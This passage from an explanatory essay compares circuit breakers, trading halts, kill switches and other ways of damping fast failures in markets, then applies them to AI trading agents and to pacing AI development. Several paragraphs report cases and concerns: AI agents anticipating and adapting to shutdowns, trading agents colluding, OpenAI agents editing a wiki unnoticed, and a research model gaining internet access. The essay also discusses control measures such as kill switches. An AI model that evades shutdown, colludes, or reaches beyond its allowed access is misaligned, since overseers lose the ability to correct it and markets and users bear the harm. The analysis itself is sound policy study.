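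The index fell 5 percent on the first day, triggering a 15-minute halt. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent. On 7 January the index triggered both levels again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening, after less than 15 minutes of trading. China's securities regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the breaker had drawn prices towards the threshold, because some investors sold early to avoid being locked in, but was not the main cause of the slump.

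Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed mathematically that traders who fear a halt may bring their trades forward, which makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how borrowing can produce the same result:

1. Optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares.
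2. The loans are safe only while the borrowers can sell as prices fall.
3. Once the market closes, borrowers cannot sell, so they have to repay their loans before it does.
4. As the threshold approaches, they sell to the pessimists, who will buy only at a low price.

In their model, a circuit breaker narrows the range of prices within a day, but it makes prices lower and more volatile near the threshold and makes a halt more likely. It adds a link to the feedback loop, because a fall in prices raises the chance of a halt, and that higher chance causes more selling.

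Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found signs of this in New York on 27 October 1997, when US market-wide circuit breakers took effect for the first time. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2004) reports that traders hurried to trade as the market approached the threshold that would close it.

The magnet effect may explain the speed of the Chinese collapse better than its size. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares also fell about 5 percent on 11 January, when the circuit breaker was no longer in place.

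The design was probably at fault as well. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the Chinese market for the day, which left investors little room to sell. US rules halt trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and close it for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020, US shares fell far enough to trigger the first halt on four days, but never the second. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that these halts had calmed the market and did not find a significant magnet effect. However, three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, so investors had little time to sell ahead of them.

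By the same reasoning, the 2010 halt gave traders little reason to rush, because it delayed sellers by only five seconds. It also had no fixed price threshold for traders to watch, because the exchange's system triggered the halt when it detected a chain of stop-loss orders that was about to move the price too far.

### When halts cut the wrong link

After the Flash Crash, US regulators replaced individual exchanges' trading slowdowns with pauses that apply to a share everywhere it trades. If a share's price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading it for five minutes. During the crash, Procter & Gamble and Accenture shares had been able to keep falling because a slowdown on one exchange did not stop trading on the others.

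The new rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in China. In a research note on that day's trading, SEC staff reported nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, most of them in funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and arbitrageurs keep its price close to the basket's value by buying one and selling the other. That morning, one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index fell little more than 5 percent.

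Halts were probably part of the reason. An arbitrageur who buys an underpriced fund needs to sell the shares it holds, and cannot do so safely if some of those shares have stopped trading or if the fund might halt before the trade is complete. Some funds reopened at prices far from the value of their shares because exchange rules limited how far a reopening price could move. The next trades then took the price outside the allowed range and caused another halt. Some halts interrupted prices that were recovering.

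Those pauses in 2015 lasted 60 times as long as the five-second halt in Chicago, but the important difference was that they stopped hundreds of related securities at different moments, which disrupted the arbitrage that brings buyers in. The Chicago exchange had stopped one contract in the only place it traded. Exchanges later changed the reopening rules so that a halt continues, and the range of permitted prices widens, until buy and sell orders can be matched.

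The worked loop includes only links that make things worse. In a market, the same link can carry selling at one moment and buying at the next, so a regulator who cuts a fifth of the links at random could raise n. Cutting a link is more clearly safe when it has no stabilizing role. For example, nobody is waiting for the answer to an abandoned request, which is why engineers can end a retry storm by turning requests away.

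### Kill switches

A *kill switch* turns off only the system causing the trouble, whereas a circuit breaker halts trading for everybody. A kill switch suits a failure like Knight Capital's, where one firm's program was at fault and the market worked normally without it. Staff at Tyler Capital used one within 30 minutes of losing their view of a trading program.

In the lecture slides *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) doubts that an off switch would work for AI across the financial system. He argues that firms may depend on AI so heavily that turning it off does more harm than leaving it on, and that many AI systems in different institutions interact, so a switch in one firm leaves the others' systems running. He also thinks AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

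The objection about dependence seems the strongest. On 6 May 2010, many firms' programs withdrew to protect the firms, which removed buyers from the market. A switch that deliberately stopped every AI trader at once could have the same effect. This would be less dangerous if something else could take over, so the system needs slack for a kill switch to be usable. Automation may also remove the people who could step in, since Danielsson expects it to eliminate many junior jobs in risk and operations.

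Danielsson's point about anticipation applies even to an AI with no goal of surviving. A program trained to avoid losses could learn that a shutdown leaves it stuck with its holdings, and sell when a shutdown looks likely, which would be the magnet effect again. This would be hard to test on real systems because market-wide shutdowns are rare, and he notes that AI has few crises to learn from.

Danielsson prefers central bank support with preset rules. Central banks usually keep the terms of a rescue vague so that firms do not count on one. If they instead committed to act once prices fell by a set amount, an AI trader would gain nothing from a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further. This threshold would discourage selling, whereas a circuit breaker's threshold encourages it. This support is correcting feedback that needs no human decision on the day, so it could keep up with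 fast traders. However, firms may borrow more because they expect a rescue, and Danielsson warns that traders could game a badly designed rule.

### What the Bank of England has suggested

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of market-wide kill switches at a conference in Portugal on 30 June 2026. Her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), lists it among things that simulations could explore, along with whether trading agents' objectives could include public policy goals and whether markets that use such agents are resilient enough. Press coverage made the idea sound firmer than it was, although The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) noted that the speech proposed no specific rules.

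She was concerned less about speed than about agents responding alike to the same prompts or triggers, which could amplify volatility under stress. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Kohli's results suggest that such work should look at the agents' risk rules, because varying those helped far more than spreading clients over more AI providers.

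Breeden also thought that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". If she is right, regulators lose the most obvious way to slow agents down, and correction has to come from automatic rules or from the agents' design.

Her proposals about cyberattacks involve adding slack. She asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian banking program launched in 2022. Measures like these would help regardless of how a failure began. They might also answer Danielsson's objection, because a bank with a separate backup can switch off a faulty system and keep operating.

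The Bank's position hardened a little over the following months. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted an AI kill switch before regulation arrives. On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten market liquidity.

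Hall had similarly warned in an earlier speech, covered in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, that heads of trading would be responsible for what their agents did. Personal responsibility helps with correction because it gives someone a motive to watch the agents. A kill switch is poorly suited to stopping collusion, because agents that learn to push a price up together and sell at the top make steady profits, and nothing looks wrong until the price falls.

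The next edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also said that common technologies and providers deepen the connections between firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) highlighted another passage, which said that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond even when each agent works as intended. This is the speed explanation, and it resembles Danielsson and Uthemann's model, in which a reliable exit for some investors can create a run.

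Few agents have that power yet. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarized in Business Quarter, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people control, 46 percent let agents act within set limits, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had given any agent broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to grow as agents gain authority. This resembles a staged release and has the same weakness, because agents with narrow powers in a calm market may never face the conditions that would make them sell together.

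### Slowing and stopping AI development

AI companies have begun to apply some of the same interventions to their own work. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and on alignment, which means making a model behave as intended.

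The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calculated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the 42-day delay at one step would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth as long. One likely reason is that other work continues in the meantime, including Anthropic's own smaller-scale research. A delay at one step delays the whole process by its full length only if all the other work has to wait for it.

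The six-week delay would be worth little as a change of pace alone, but it could also allow improvements in security. The forecast would not count these because it measures only the time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing. Robodebt's pause in early 2017 shows that a program can restart with the same flaw if the time is not used to fix it.

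Amodei also announced, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait targets a reinforcing loop in which better models help build better models. It lengthens each round but does not weaken the loop, because the new model helps just as much after 14 days.

An AI company that slows down alone faces the same problem as a trading firm that does, which is that it loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. In June, Anthropic suggested that a lasting pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted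 in the article, doubted that the company meant it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. Under that definition, one company's delay counts as pacing only if its rivals do not reach that level first.

OpenAI has worked on correction delay, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Whether that is fast depends on what the model is doing. In a loop with n at 1.2, activity grows by only 12 percent in 35 seconds at one round a minute, but about 1,100-fold at one round a second.

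A switch's response time also excludes the delay before somebody gives the order to use it. Nobody noticed the OpenAI agents' edits to a German programming wiki for months, and a switch that acts in 35 seconds would have shortened that delay by almost nothing. Knight Capital had the same problem, though its delay lasted minutes.

After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI took another measure and began to run frontier training without any live connection to the internet. This works without anyone noticing a problem and however fast a failure unfolds, as long as the barrier holds, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing it. Danielsson's objection about dependence has little force here, since hardly anyone outside the company relies on a model that is still in training, but it would be much stronger against switching off a model that millions of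 customers use.

### Failures with no loop to break

Slow failures need a different intervention, which is to stop them sooner. Robodebt raised an average of about $33 million in debts a month, so stopping it a year sooner would have prevented about $400 million. It had no feedback loop, so there was no threshold below which the failure would have died out on its own. Halving its pace would have prevented as much debt as stopping it halfway through, but stopping it would also have spared people who had not yet received a demand.

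Shortening a delay of years depends on who receives a warning and what that person can do. The Robodebt commission's three-month limit on draft legal opinions works like a circuit breaker because it forces a decision by a fixed date, even if nobody feels urgency. A government could go further and let an automated program lapse unless an independent body renews it. This rule would catch a slow failure only if the reviewers asked the right question and had evidence from outside the program, such as results from patrols sent to random districts. It would also delay useful programs, and reviewers who have approved many sound programs may check later ones less carefully.

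The table sets each lever against the failures it suits. The evidence for most of them comes from a few cases or from simulations.

| Lever | Quantity it changes | Evidence | Side effects | Failures it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed bumps and batch auctions | Pace, by fractions of a second | Strong on the cost of races between traders, weak on crashes | Can raise costs on other exchanges | Loops among the fastest programs |
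| Spreading out sales | Pace, relative to how fast buyers return | Orderly gilt sales in 2026; a 24 percent cut in tail liquidation in Kohli's simulation | The seller bears more risk | Forced selling after losses |
| Fewer or weaker links | Feedback strength | Retry storms ended when operators turned requests away | Can remove stabilizing links, such as arbitrage | Reinforcing loops only slightly above the threshold |
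| Pauses and circuit breakers | Feedback strength and slack in time | Recovery after five seconds in 2010; failure in China in 2016 | Selling ahead of the halt; broken arbitrage | Panics in which willing buyers need time |
| Kill switches | The intervening part of correction delay | Worked at Tyler Capital; untested across a market | Stops services that people depend on | One faulty program, once someone has noticed it |
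| Spare capacity and preset support | Slack | Servers with lower load recovered; sturdier LDI funds in 2026 | Idle resources; more borrowing if firms expect a rescue | Overloads and sudden shocks |
| Varied rules | Similarity | A 52 percent cut in tail liquidation in Kohli's simulation | Little help when actors already reach their limits at different times | Many actors answering one signal |
| Staged release | Similarity and correction delay | Arithmetic on the CrowdStrike case | Later protection for most users | Faulty updates that show up quickly |
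| Independent review with power to stop | Correction delay, mainly in sensing and deciding | Robodebt ended within about two months of the Solicitor-General's advice | Delays sound programs; reviews can become routine | Slow failures, with or without a loop |
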